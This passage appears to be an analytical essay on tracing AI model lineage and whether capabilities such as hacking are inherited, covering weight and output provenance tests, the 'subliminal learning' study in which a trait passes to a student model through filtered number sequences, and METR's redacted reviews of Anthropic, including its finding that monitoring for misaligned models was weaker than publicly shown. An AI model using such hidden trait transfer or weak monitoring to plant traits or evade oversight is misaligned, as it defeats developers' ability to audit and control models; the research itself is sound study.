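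Since August 2025, EU law has required developers that bring a new general-purpose model to the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Commission's template for the summary covers all stages of training. Developers use it to report the main public datasets, the most heavily scraped websites, the amount of data in broad ranges, and the names of other companies' models that generated training text. They also report whether the model is a modified version of one already on the market.

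An honest summary of the training data would help identify a model trained on the outputs of another company's model, and sometimes an undisclosed base model. It would help much less in detecting leaked test questions, because a list of websites doesn't show which pages the developer used. It would also leave out internal checkpoints that never reached the market. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, and a lineage analysis needs those older models for comparison.

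### What outsiders can still test

*Model Lakes for Cross-Model Understanding* (Pal, 2026) distinguishes three views of a model: its history, its internal make-up and its behaviour. Outsiders can usually observe only the behaviour of a closed model, but they can also examine an open-weight model's parameters, which can reveal shared ancestry even if the developer doesn't disclose it.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test for whether two models started from separate random weights. It relies on the fact that the internal units in a layer have no natural order. If a developer had trained from another random start, the same network with its units in a different order would have been an equally likely result. The test works like this:

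1. Measure how closely the units of model A match those of model B, position by position.
2. Shuffle the units of A in a way that leaves its behaviour unchanged, and measure the match again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 99 times.
4. If A and B are independent, A's real order has only a 1 in 100 chance of giving the closest match.

The result doesn't depend on what text either model was trained on. On 210 pairs from 21 open-weight models, the tests identified every related pair, even after extensive fine-tuning. A second version works even when the architecture has changed and can locate the shared parts, but it doesn't give an exact probability. It showed, for example, how Meta cut down Llama 3.1-8B to create the starting point for Llama 3.2-3B.

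An evaluator without access to the weights can still compare models' outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a method that gives two models the same prompts and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. In tests on more than 600 small models, 90 to 95 percent of the pairs the method flagged were related, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the related pairs.

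Agreement between strong models is harder to interpret. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Pal reports that one model's written reasoning can lead separately trained models to the same answer, including a wrong one, so prompts for comparing outputs should not include any model's reasoning.

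Testing a model on material newer than its training data is still the best check for leakage that works on closed models. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test that regularly adds dated problems, one DeepSeek model's scores dropped sharply on problems published from September 2023 onward, while the scores of OpenAI's models stayed fairly stable over the same months. For hacking, the evaluator can use flaws that nobody had disclosed when training ended. The FreeBSD flaw in Fort's tests no longer qualifies, since the training data of any model trained after April 2026 may include descriptions of it. The method also requires that the developer report the cut-off date truthfully, that the model have no web access during the test, and that it not be updated without notice.

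These tools are still immature. Pal notes that researchers lack a large collection of models with known family histories on which to measure their error rates. Bengio and colleagues list tools for tracing the origin of harmful models as a research priority for open-weight models.

### Why shared ancestry doesn't show that a skill was inherited

Suppose two open-weight models each solve 15 of 20 hacking tasks, one came out six months before the other, and a test of their weights shows that they are related. The later model may have been built from the earlier one and inherited the skill. Or both may have been built from the same base model, which solves only 1 of the 20 tasks, in which case each developer taught the skill separately during post-training. The weight test gives the same result in both cases, and the release order is consistent with either.

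Even a model built from an earlier model's weights may have lost the skill during later training and learned it again. To show that the skill was inherited, an evaluator would have to find it at the point where the two models separated and in the checkpoints between that point and the later model. Models with unrelated weights may still be connected, because one can be trained on the other's answers.

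Whether a model picks up a trait from its training data can depend on which base model it started from. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a model to favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on them. The second copy then named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 percent of answers, up from 12 percent. Numbers from a model without the prompt had no such effect. The effect usually disappeared when the two models had different base models, but it did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same initial weights.

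The mathematics explains why the starting point matters. Let *J* be the matrix that turns a small change in a model's parameters into the resulting change in its outputs. If learning to love owls moved the teacher's parameters by *d*, its outputs changed by *Jd*. A student at the same starting point that takes one small step toward copying those outputs, with squared error as the measure, moves its parameters in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

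*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the training examples were about. A student with a different starting point has a different *J*, and the guarantee fails.

In a small test with image classifiers, the same mechanism transferred a skill. The student was shown images of random noise and trained to imitate a teacher's extra outputs, which had nothing to do with digits, yet it learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits. Nobody has shown that a complex skill such as hacking can pass between language models this way, and such a skill may well be far too specific to transfer. But an evaluator who reads all of a model's training text and finds no trace of a trait still can't rule out the text as its source. They also need to know which model wrote the text, and whether it shared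 a starting point with the student.

### What METR saw and readers cannot

Outside evaluators with access can get past some of these obstacles. METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 show how far.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, so readers can see the whole argument, though not the examples behind the judgment about monitoring.

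The November work, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went much deeper, drawing on about 11 weeks of access. According to thezvi's account of the report, METR saw benchmark scores for internal models, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and how much computing power Anthropic had used for training in different areas. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. This is close to the record one would want for a lineage analysis, although METR was asking how fast Anthropic's models were improving and why, rather than where their component skills came from.

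METR's access let it confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, which outsiders could not do. It attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, with wide uncertainty. Staff members estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration.

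Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative and refused a small number of data requests. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. This reasonable worry also applies to lineage analysis, since a record of which training produced which skill is also a guide to producing that skill.

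Redaction sometimes matters less than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, states that it omitted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal research tests and a staff survey. Statements like these let readers tell which findings they can check and which rest on an evaluator's word, and any lineage claim based on private data should include one.

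METR had extensive access, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The records describe what Anthropic did, but working out which part caused a gain still takes an experiment.

### A ladder of claims

A lineage claim should be no stronger than its evidence. The claims below run roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest.

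| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier model passed this test | The exact version, scaffold and budget, the number of successes, and checked transcripts | Anyone with access to the model |
| The earlier model had the skill | Success on varied, fresh tasks, with leakage and cheating ruled out | Anyone with access to the model |
| The later model descends from the earlier one | Related weights, plus records that show the direction | Outsiders for some open-weight models, otherwise the developer |
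| The later model inherited the skill | The skill at the branching point and at the checkpoints since | The developer, or outsiders if it has released the checkpoints |
| The later capability requires the skill | No success without the skill, across several routes and a stated scaffold | Anyone who can block the skill and retest |
| This skill caused the later capability | Training runs from one checkpoint that differ only in whether the model has the skill | The developer, or researchers working with small open models |

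For Mythos Preview, the public evidence supports the second claim about Opus 4.6 and simple flaws, since Opus 4.6 could spot these flaws when given the right function. Outsiders can't test the third claim because they have neither model's weights. They could still investigate the fifth claim, since a capability can require a skill regardless of how the model acquired it.

The last claim needs a controlled experiment. A developer could make two copies of a checkpoint, train the skill out of one and an unrelated skill out of the other, and then give both the same further training. Suppose the copy that kept the skill completes a simulated attack in 40 of 100 runs, the copy that lost it does so in 8 of 100, and tests confirm that the lost skill hasn't come back. If repeating the training gives similar results, the skill causes much of the capability. It still isn't a strict precursor, because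 eight runs succeeded without it.
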